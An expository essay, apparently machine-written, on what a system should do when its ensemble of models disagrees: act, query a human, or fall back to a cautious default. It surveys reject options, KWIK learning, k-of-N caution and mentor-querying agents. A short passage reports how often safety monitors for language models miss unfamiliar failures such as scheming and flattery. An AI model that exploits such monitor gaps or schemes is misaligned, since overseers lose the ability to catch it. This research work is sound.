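# When Models Disagree: Asking a Human or Taking a Cautious Default

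## When to act, ask or fall back

More than one model usually fits the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Engineers can keep several of these models and use them together as an ensemble. The models mostly give the same answer on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. When they disagree, the system can act on its preferred choice anyway, send a query to a person who decides the case or takes over, or take a cautious default, such as stopping or declining. Designers choose the default because it does limited harm when nobody knows the right answer. The choice between these options dates back to the 1950s in pattern recognition, and designers of robots, medical software, driverless taxis and coding agents now face it too.

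Epidemic forecasting is a simple case in which models can fit the same data but make different predictions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, simulated an outbreak with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The model's two parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine that difference, but not β or D individually.

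For example, with β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, they grow at 0.7 − 0.5, which is also 0.2 a day. The two curves are almost the same for the first few weeks. But in a city of a million people, the first epidemic peaks with about 300,000 people infected at once and the second with about 45,000. A planning system that has to decide now whether to open emergency wards may therefore get opposite recommendations from the two models. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

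More early counts would not show which pair of values is right, because these pairs fit the observed infections equally well. In the simulation, the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on the arbitrary value of D from which it started its search. Epidemiologists therefore use other evidence to constrain the forecasts that inform policy, including data on how the virus behaves in patients, which bear on D, and data on who meets whom, which bear on β. The reason to ask a person is similar, since they may know something that the training data left out.

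D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification: a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. They also found it in real data, using genetic records from the UK Biobank to build 1,000 predictors of intraocular pressure, the pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use any one of a cluster in place of the others, and the 1,000 predictors differed in which ones they used. They performed about equally well on British participants, but their results varied much more on "non-British" participants. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets. A predictor's rank on the British test was a poor guide to its rank on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

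Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink around lesions doctors had already judged cancerous. Using the ink helps any network trained on those pictures, so all the networks in an ensemble could share this fault and agree. Even when the fault varies between networks, retraining with new random seeds produces only some of the models that would fit the data. So although disagreement shows that the data left something open, models may agree only because nobody built one that would disagree.

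### Missing knowledge and chance

Suppose ten models each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. They agree completely, and the outcome is as uncertain as it can be. Now suppose five models give a medical image a 100% chance of showing a tumour and the other five give it 0%. The average is again 50%, but this time the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models.

Researchers call the coin's kind of uncertainty aleatoric (relating to chance) and the other kind epistemic (relating to knowledge). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what somebody who knew the true probabilities would still face. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. A popular formula separates them by Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty:

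*epistemic part = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions*

This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the coin and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the divided ensemble. In this scheme, disagreement among the members is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The formula is less reliable than its popularity suggests. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean several different quantities each. A designer wants to know how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited further data. With finite data, the difference above only estimates this, and the estimate can be far off. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift. *JUCAL* points out that an additional measurement can remove uncertainty that would remain however many examples of the old kind were added.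 For example, a doctor who can order another scan may resolve a case that looked like pure chance to the models.

Still, the distinction matters when deciding whether to ask a person, who can supply missing knowledge but cannot predict a coin toss. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision being made, as the loss a decision-maker should expect from the best action available under current beliefs. This expected loss equals the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is a logarithmic penalty on probabilities. Two users of the same ensemble may therefore need different measures of uncertainty, because different mistakes harm them.

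### Earlier forms of the idea

The oldest version needs only one model. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. The system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold set by the penalty for rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The system then answers only when one label has a probability above 0.8, so it answers at 0.88 just as it does at 0.96.

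*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses are wrong. These probabilities are especially likely to be wrong far from the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats two reasons to reject separately: ambiguity, where the label is unclear in a region, and novelty, where the system had little or no training data. A single model can assign a high probability to a label for a novel input, and Chow's rule will then accept the prediction. Consulting several models is one way to catch such inputs.

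In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky used disagreement between models to choose which labels to ask for. They trained a committee of models on the same data, looked for an input that half the committee classified as positive and half as negative, and asked a teacher for the right label. A guessing game shows why this helps. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and each question reveals whether it is higher or lower than a chosen number. Asking about the middle of the remaining interval halves it, so ten questions shrink the interval about a thousandfold. With randomly chosen questions, the error falls much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to their number. An input that splits the committee evenly approximates the midpoint when it can't be calculated. The purpose was efficient training, though, in a setting where disagreement caused no harm and the teacher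 was always right.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, moved the question to the moment of use. A learner in their framework, KWIK for short, must either answer accurately or answer "I don't know", and there must be a limit on how often it gives the second reply. Their simplest algorithm for a finite set of candidate rules works as follows:

1. Keep every rule that fits all the answers so far.
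2. On a new input, compute what each surviving rule predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they differ, say "I don't know", obtain the true answer and discard the rules that got it wrong.

Each query removes at least one rule, so a set of N rules needs at most N − 1 queries. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where one patron starts fights and another always prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 queries to predict whether a fight will break out on any evening. Memorising the outcome for each possible crowd could take 1,024 queries.

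Guaranteeing that a learner is never wrong can require many more queries. For some families of rules on n variables, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can need a number of queries that grows like 2 to the power n/2. The framework also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this a major limitation and try to relax it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. Finally, the algorithm above assumes that its informant is always right. A single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true rule, and the remaining rules may then agree on a wrong prediction.

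AI safety researchers took up this line of work in 2016, when *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed "inductive ambiguity identification" first among eight problems. The name came from an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The problem is to build systems that detect when the training data leave a classification open, and that query the user only when necessary. The 2016 agenda illustrates this with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A system that solved the problem would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and would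 ask the user.

Taylor and colleagues set a strict standard of no significant mistakes after some period. A method that includes the right answer 95% of the time does not meet it. KWIK comes closer, but in 2016 efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple families of rules. Designers of most deployed systems use a looser standard, weighing the harm from errors against what it takes to avoid them.

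### What each option costs

The weighing takes one line per option. Let p be the chance that the system's preferred action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let c be the cost of a query in attention and delay, and e the chance that the action is still wrong after the person has answered. Let d be the cost of the cautious default. The expected costs are:

- acting: pL
- asking: c + eL
- taking the default: d

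The system should take the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose L = 1000, c = 5 and d = 40, all in the same unit, and e = 2%. The expected loss from asking is then c + eL = 5 + 20 = 25. This is less than the default's 40, so the system never takes the default. The expected loss from acting is pL, which equals 25 when p = 2.5%, so the system acts when p is below that level and asks when it is above.

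Approval fatigue is a familiar problem for people who confirm a coding agent's steps. If it raises e to 5%, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 50 = 55. The default, at 40, is then the better alternative, and the system stops acting at p = 4%.

| Chance p of a wrong action | Acting | Asking, e = 2% | Asking, e = 5% | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 25 | 55 | 40 |
| 3% | 30 | 25 | 55 | 40 |
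| 5% | 50 | 25 | 55 | 40 |

In the middle row, where p = 3%, the system should consult an alert reviewer but go ahead alone if the reviewer is tired. Worse oversight favors more autonomy here because acting alone has a lower expected loss than either asking the tired reviewer or falling back.

In this model, whether to stop acting depends on p, and the choice between asking and the default depends on c, e and d, with L setting how much a wrong answer matters. With the other figures as above, asking is better than the default when e is below (40 − 5)/1000, or 3.5%. To find out whether human review is worth having, a designer should therefore measure how often reviewers are wrong, because more precise estimates of p will not answer that question.

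Raising the stakes can make the default better than asking, because the reviewer also makes mistakes. If e stays at 2% and the default at 40, raising L to 10,000 brings the expected loss from asking to 205. The two options are equal at L = 1,750, and above that the default is better. When asking is the only alternative to acting, the system should switch to asking at p = c/L + e, which never falls below e however large L becomes.

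Chow's rule is the two-way version of this. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states its general form, which is to reject when the expected loss of the best prediction exceeds a fixed loss for rejecting. That single figure covers whatever happens after the rejection, whether the reviewer is tired, alert or absent. Splitting it into c + eL and d takes the reviewer into account.

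The formula also requires p, but an ensemble only measures disagreement, for example as the variance of its members' outputs. To convert disagreement into a probability, designers have to collect cases with known outcomes and count how often the preferred action was wrong at each level of disagreement. If a new situation differs from those cases, the conversion may fail just when the system depends on it. Suppose the true p is 5% but the system estimates 2%. It acts, at an expected cost of 50, when asking would have cost 25.

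### When the simple model fails

The model's least realistic assumption is that the reviewer's error rate, e, is fixed. Cases on which the models disagree may also be hard for people, who often look at the same blurred picture or incomplete record. A reviewer who gets 2% of ordinary cases wrong may do far worse on the cases a system refers to them.

Suppose the reviewer removes only half of the system's errors, so e = p/2. Asking then has an expected loss of 5 + 500p, so the system should act when p is below 1%, ask when p is between 1% and 7%, and take the default without asking when p is above 7%. Unlike in the simple model, p now affects the choice between asking and the default. If the uncertainty is pure chance, the reviewer removes no errors, so e = p. Asking then has an expected loss of 5 + 1000p, which is always worse than acting.

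The person's error rate, e, depends on what information they have. In the epidemic example, a clinician who knows how long patients stay infectious can choose between the two forecasts however far apart they are, but a second statistician with the same early case counts cannot. The formula should therefore use the error rate on the flagged cases, since an average over all cases may be badly misleading.

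*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. A single text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this service. LookOut then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking and going ahead. Each is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. Below the lower one the program did nothing, between the two it asked, and above the upper one it went ahead. Horvitz also let the thresholds vary with the user's situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should then need a higher probability before it acts.

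The three cost lines leave out the time a query takes, and the system has to do something while it waits. If the user did not reply, LookOut waited for a period that depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A user who ignored it had at most a few extra clicks to make. Taylor and colleagues likewise assume that a system can suspend its activities while it consults a person. Pausing is harmless for a program that sorts photographs, but much less so for a driverless taxi stopped in traffic.

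Any estimate of the loss from asking a human should include the loss from waiting for a reply. In the worked example with alert reviewers, the loss from asking was 15 lower than the loss from the default. If each minute of waiting adds 1, a reply that takes longer than fifteen minutes makes asking worse than taking the default at the start. A designer who adds a human reviewer therefore still has to choose a default and know how long the system can safely stay in it.

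## An image classifier that learns when to be cautious

In the examples so far, a designer decides in advance which action is cautious. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether an agent could learn this from experience. They trained the agent on 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. For each picture, the agent picks one of eleven actions. Ten stand for the digits 0 to 9 and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers call "ask for help", earns 0.25 whatever the picture shows. The agent receives the actions only as numbers, so nothing marks the eleventh as special. After training, the agent is tested on pictures of clothes and letters, for which it gets no feedback.

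A person shown an ankle boot would probably ask for help and take the 0.25 reward, since no digit fits. A conventional agent, which trains one network to predict the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, asked for help on under 2% of the clothing pictures. The network predicts a reward for each of the ten digits, and if any of these predictions is above 0.25, the agent picks a digit instead of asking for help.

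### Why the models agree about help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues replaced the single network with an ensemble of 2,000, each of which predicts the reward for every action. The networks all learn from the same digits, but each starts with different random weights and sees the pictures in a different order. They make nearly the same predictions on new digits. Training on digits provides little information about boots, so one network might predict a reward of 0.8 for calling a boot a 1 while another predicts 0.1.

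For the help action, the networks' predictions stay close together even on a picture of a boot. The last layer of a network predicts an action's reward by taking a weighted sum of features of the picture and adding a fixed number, the bias. The simplest way to predict a constant 0.25 is to set the weights to zero and the bias to 0.25. If training favours small weights, every network moves towards this solution, in which the picture has no effect on the prediction. This solution doesn't work for the digit actions, because their rewards depend on the picture.

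This explanation assumes that training favors small weights. The digit networks had no weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large weights, so this bias would have to come from some less direct effect of training. The networks also need enough data to learn that the reward is constant. In a version with noisy rewards, the more pessimistic agents were more cautious when the ensemble was trained on 10% of the digits, but not when it was trained on 1%.

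### Training against the worst models

The agent still needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that takes the disagreement into account. It gets one from k-of-N optimisation, which Chen and Bowling introduced in 2012:

1. Draw N reward models at random from the ensemble.
2. Compute what the current policy would earn under each.
3. Keep the k models under which it would earn least, and average their rewards.
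4. Shift the policy towards actions that do better under this average, then repeat with N new models.

The method optimizes the policy for the average result when k equals N, and for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. The digit experiments needed 2,000 models because they ran 100 rounds with N up to 20. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the gap between the best policy found in T rounds and the ideal k-of-N policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

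Take three models, two unfamiliar pictures and two actions, which are to guess a particular digit or to choose help. The models predict these rewards:

| | Guess on picture 1 | Guess on picture 2 | Average for guessing on both | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Suppose the agent faces only picture 1. Under 3-of-3, guessing has an average predicted reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for help, so the agent guesses. Under 2-of-3, the two lowest predictions for guessing, 0.0 and 0.6, average 0.3, so it still guesses. Under 1-of-3, only model B's prediction of 0.0 counts, so the agent chooses help. The same happens on picture 2, with model A in place of B.

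Now suppose the agent needs one policy for both pictures. Guessing on both earns 0.45 under the worst model, more than the 0.25 from help. The 1-of-3 policy therefore guesses on both, although it would choose help on either one alone. Model A's high prediction for picture 1 makes up for its low prediction for picture 2.

The experiment tested both conditions, and their results differ in the same way. When one policy had to cover all the pictures, the policy trained with the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, chose help on 29% of the 10,000 clothing pictures and about 6% of the 20,800 letters. When the researchers optimised the policy for each picture separately, the same setting led to help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letters. Over thousands of pictures, a model's high and low predictions largely cancel, so the worst model of twenty is only slightly worse than a typical one.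 This cancelling can't happen when the policy is optimised for a single picture.

In the single-image condition, 1-of-20 chose help on about 2% of familiar test digits. Many of the letters it labelled as digits were lookalikes such as O, S, I and Z. It also labelled the remaining 11% of clothing pictures (about 1,100) as digits.

In the version with noisy rewards, caution did not reduce mistakes on familiar digits. After training on all the digits, the single-image 1-of-20 policy classified 96.6% of test digits correctly, asked for help on 2.5%, and got 0.9% wrong. The 10-of-10 policy, which ignores risk, got 0.6% wrong. With 1% of the training data, the difference was larger: the 1-of-20 policy got 7.2% wrong and the 10-of-10 policy got 3.6% wrong.

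A likely reason is that these policies can choose at random between actions. If two models are each certain of a different digit, choosing randomly between the two earns 0.5 on average under either model, twice the reward for asking for help. If the models split evenly between m digits, a random choice among them earns 1/m on average, so asking for help is better only when m is more than four. An agent whose models are split between a 4 and a 9 therefore guesses, even though a person could easily tell which digit it is.

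### When the cautious action is harder to find

When the agent chooses "help", nobody answers and it receives a fixed reward of 0.25, so asking for help is the same as taking the cautious default. This reward replaces the earlier loss formula's penalties for delay and for the reviewer's errors. The agent also learns nothing by choosing help, whereas a KWIK learner uses each answer to discard wrong rules. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can find a safe option, but not whether a person's answer would be useful.

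An action that always pays the same is easy to find, so the next task removes it. There are ten actions, numbered 0 to 9, and action *a* earns *a* + 1 when it matches the digit and loses (*a* + 2)/9 when it doesn't. Action 0 can win 1 or lose about 0.22, while action 9 can win 10 or lose about 1.22. For an agent that knows nothing about the picture, every action has the same expected reward:

*(a + 1)/10 − 9/10 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1*

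The low-numbered actions are cautious only because they put less at stake. On clothing pictures, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies consistently chose lower-numbered actions than the policies that ignore risk. The differences were smaller on letters.

Another version brings back the help action but adds a signal showing whether help is available. Choosing help gives a reward of 0.05 when it is available and about -1.22 when it isn't, which makes it the worst option. The cautious policies chose help much more often on clothing when the signal was on. When it was off, they never chose help and moved to the low-numbered actions instead, so they had learned that help was safe only when it was available.

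The last task is a small driving simulation with two road lanes and a ditch on each side. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward and loses 2 for each ditch space it crosses. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is twice the car's speed. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, so the models have no data on road collisions. In the test, obstacles also appear on the road. Policies that ignored risk almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some reward models predicted that the penalty for collisions in the ditch also applied on the road, and k-of-N training gave these models more weight.

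In this simulation, the agent knows exactly how the car will move and is uncertain only about rewards, which is a large simplification. Mohammedalamen and colleagues open their paper with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. Snow changes both how the road looks and how the car grips it. Their method would not cover the change in grip, and they describe uncertainty about the outcomes of actions as an unsolved problem.

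Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, applied k-of-N to a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot sees rewards in only half of a room, and the other half contains plants of unfamiliar types. With a single reward model, the robot watered one of these plants about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the half with visible rewards. That plant's code was the inverse of the code for a cactus, which the robot had learned not to water. With an ensemble of 500 reward models, the robot's 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies watered the unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often, and watered ordinary plants somewhat more than it had with the single model. The evidence comes mostly from this one plant, since the robot rarely or never watered the other unfamiliar types even with the single model.

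### When all the members are wrong

K-of-N training depends on disagreement among the models. If all twenty have learned the same shortcut, such as relying on the surgical ink around skin lesions, the worst of them makes the same mistakes as the rest.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a network can tell apart by the animal or by the background. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that works. If that is the background, all the members may classify a cow in the desert as a camel.

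Lee and colleagues therefore train the members to differ. They use one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. They also need unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Training minimises three quantities together, with weights λ₁ and λ₂ that the designer sets:

*errors on the labelled pictures + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on the new pictures + λ₂ × penalty for unbalanced labels*

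Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one head's answers from another's. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" half the time. If they always agree or always disagree, the mutual information is 1 bit. Heads that always disagree may still be using the same feature, with one reversing the other's answers. If their answers are independent, they agree half the time and the mutual information is 0. Minimising mutual information therefore pushes the heads towards different features, such as the animal and the background. The last term keeps a head from giving every new picture the same label.

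The system then finds the new pictures on which the heads differ most. A person labels a few of them, and the system keeps the head that got the most right. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose the head.

Lee and colleagues tested this on bird pictures in which every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird was on land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better network raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Asking a person helped little when both networks had learned the same shortcut. Two heads trained to differ reached 82.4%.

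The method needs pictures from the new setting in advance, which an agent meeting its first boot does not have. It can also do worse than established methods. On a set of celebrity faces, one such method reached 81.1% on the worst group, against 55.0% for Lee and colleagues' method, when the researchers tuned both using group labels. Rubinstein and Scimeca (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, removed the need for new pictures by training members to disagree on hard examples from the training set. They report that using this disagreement to detect unfamiliar pictures worked better than many existing methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

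### Does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs in current models?

The 2025 and 2026 results depend heavily on how the ensemble members were produced. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a 2026 review, still ranks deep ensembles, whose members are trained separately from different random starts, as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty. Their strengths include detecting unfamiliar inputs. But this ranking is based on benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, and the advantage of deep ensembles narrows once each member's probabilities are well calibrated.

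Training many full networks takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that use less can lose the disagreement between members. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares a full ensemble with a lower-compute variant on MNIST. Members of the full ensemble disagreed substantially, but members of the variant almost never did, even on unfamiliar pictures. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes the same risk for heads that share a frozen network, and proposes training them to disagree on unfamiliar data, much as Lee and colleagues did.

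Training networks fully separately doesn't always help either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained networks for graph data had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their outputs still agreed under distribution shift, even as their errors grew.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to flag unsafe conversations with language models, then tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data, including scheming and extreme flattery. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations would trigger a false alarm. A single classifier caught 38.8% of the new failures on average, and an ensemble of five caught 37.1%. The ensemble used its members' highest score, which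 resembles a 1-of-5 rule, but the scores were so highly correlated that this made little difference.

A shared starting point probably explains part of this. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from a pre-trained language model, whereas the digit networks learned from scratch. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two language-model judges that differed only in the random seed of their later training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Models with a shared starting point can still disagree. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads on one language model disagreed about the same answers. But the prompts were standard test prompts, so the result does not show that disagreement rises on unfamiliar ones.

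Feng and colleagues raised the share of failures caught to 44.8% by adding a direct measure of unfamiliarity, which is how far a conversation's internal representation lies from the training data. However, the detector also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to its training data cut this to 7.6%. Without such examples, a detector like this would send a reviewer almost every conversation in a new language.

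Using models from different developers is another option, but they often share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

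Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on 15.7%, and at least one model was right on about nine in ten of those. A system that asked a person whenever any model disagreed with the vote would therefore have flagged most of the vote's errors, but it would also have asked about every question that only one weak model got wrong.

For agents that act over time, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including one based on ensemble disagreement, in a simulated moon landing. Several reliably detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to its controls were hard to detect.

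Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. When members of an ensemble trained on cats and dogs disagree, they disagree about which of the two labels fits, not about whether the picture shows either animal. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the members would converge and stop disagreeing, but an aeroplane would still be just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues demonstrated this using an approximate distribution over the weights of one network's last layer rather than a full ensemble. The digit experiment with noisy rewards still fits their argument, because pessimistic training increased the use of help more when the reward models had learned from 6,000 digits than when they had learned from all 60,000.

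## Formal agents that consult a mentor when their models disagree

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed two theoretical agents that, unlike the digit classifier, get a reply when they ask for help. A mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy, picks the action for them, and they learn from the choice. Cohen and Hutter wanted to find out what a cautious learner could guarantee if limits on computation were ignored.

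Most earlier proofs about learning by imitation assume that the world restarts after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driving program that gets a new car whenever it crashes. Their learner gets no restarts, so it can't find out by trial and error which actions are disastrous.

### Copying the mentor

The learner, or imitator, starts with a list of candidate models of the mentor. Each model gives a probability for every action in every situation, and each has a weight that reflects how plausible it is. At every step the imitator does the following:

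1. Rank the models by weight.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to query the mentor. If the mentor acts, update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted the choice well gain weight.

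A smaller α keeps more models. Suppose the weights are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The third model stays, because 0.08/0.98 is about 8%, and the fourth drops out at 2%. Now suppose the three remaining models disagree about two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The imitator takes action 1 with probability 0.2 and action 2 with probability 0.3, and it asks the mentor half the time. If later answers eliminate model C, the lowest probabilities that the remaining models give the two actions become 0.6 and 0.3, and the imitator asks only 10% of the time. If all the models gave each action 0.5, it would never ask. A mentor who chooses at random therefore triggers no queries once the models agree on the odds. The KWIK algorithm described earlier could not handle such a mentor,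 because it discards a rule after a single wrong prediction.

The minimum also limits what the imitator can do wrong. Suppose model C is correct, so the mentor takes action 1 with probability 0.2. The imitator takes it without asking with probability 0.2, and the mentor adds another 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 when asked. The total of 0.3 is 1.5 times the mentor's rate. In general, this factor is at most 1 plus the query probability, which approaches 1 as queries become rare. If the mentor would never take an action, the correct model gives it probability 0, and the imitator won't take it either. All of this depends on the imitator keeping the correct model.

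Cohen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated travel agency. The mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing yes or no on four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible mentors. A client quits once the evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities reaches 100 to 1. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of the requests alone.

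### How strong the guarantees are

The proofs promise much less than this simulation delivered. Let w be the weight of the correct model at the start, and θ the probability of a query at a given step. Cohen and colleagues show that the correct model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In the travel example α was 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the candidates start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the correct one is at most about 5 in a billion. They also prove a limit on queries:

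*expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³*

Because the sum is finite, θ has to shrink, but the total number of queries can still grow without end. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the mentor would receive about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. For the travel agency, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, compared with the 487 queries the imitator actually made. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

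Another theorem covers whole sequences of events. If an event would have been very unlikely with the mentor acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting. This holds only if the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. But the bound falls very slowly, roughly with the cube of a logarithm. With the travel agency's numbers, it would rule out an event only if the event's probability under the mentor had more than 10¹⁶ zeros after the decimal point. The result matters mainly because nobody had previously proved anything like it for a world that doesn't restart.

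### Choosing by the worst plausible model

An imitator can at best match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already described an agent that can do better because it pursues reward directly. Its world models predict the observations and rewards that follow each action, so they cover the consequences of actions, which k-of-N training left out.

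The agent scores a policy by its value, the expected future reward with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then decides as follows:

1. Add world models to a set, most probable first, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share β.
2. For each policy, find its lowest value under any model in the set.
3. Pick the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and call that value Y.
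4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. Compute X, the value the mentor would obtain if both were right.
5. Draw a positive random number Z. Ask the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0. Otherwise follow the chosen policy.

Suppose a delivery robot on the shore of a frozen lake has two world models. One, with weight 0.9, predicts that the ice will hold, and the other, with weight 0.1, predicts that it is thin. The robot has a single model of the mentor, who usually crosses close to the shore.

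| | Ice holds (0.9) | Ice is thin (0.1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the middle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drive round | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mentor's route | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With β = 0.8, the set contains only the model in which the ice holds. The robot crosses the middle and expects 0.9. It never asks, because the mentor's route is worth at most 0.8. With β = 0.95, one model is no longer enough, so the set also includes the thin-ice model. The robot now prefers to drive round, so Y is 0.4.

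Nine times in ten the robot draws the model in which the ice holds, so X is 0.8, and it asks if Z is below 0.4. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, that happens in 20% of those draws. If it draws the thin-ice model, X is 0.3 and it doesn't ask. Overall it asks 18% of the time and otherwise drives round. If the thin-ice model had predicted a reward of 0 for every route, Y would be 0 and the robot would always ask.

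The two agents ask the mentor for different reasons. The imitator asks to avoid acting on a doubtful model. The worst-case rule already protects the pessimistic agent, which asks because it might be missing a reward that the mentor knows how to get. Without a mentor, the robot would always drive around the ice and never learn how thick it is.

### What the pessimistic agent achieves

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to zero. Neither result gives a time by which this happens.

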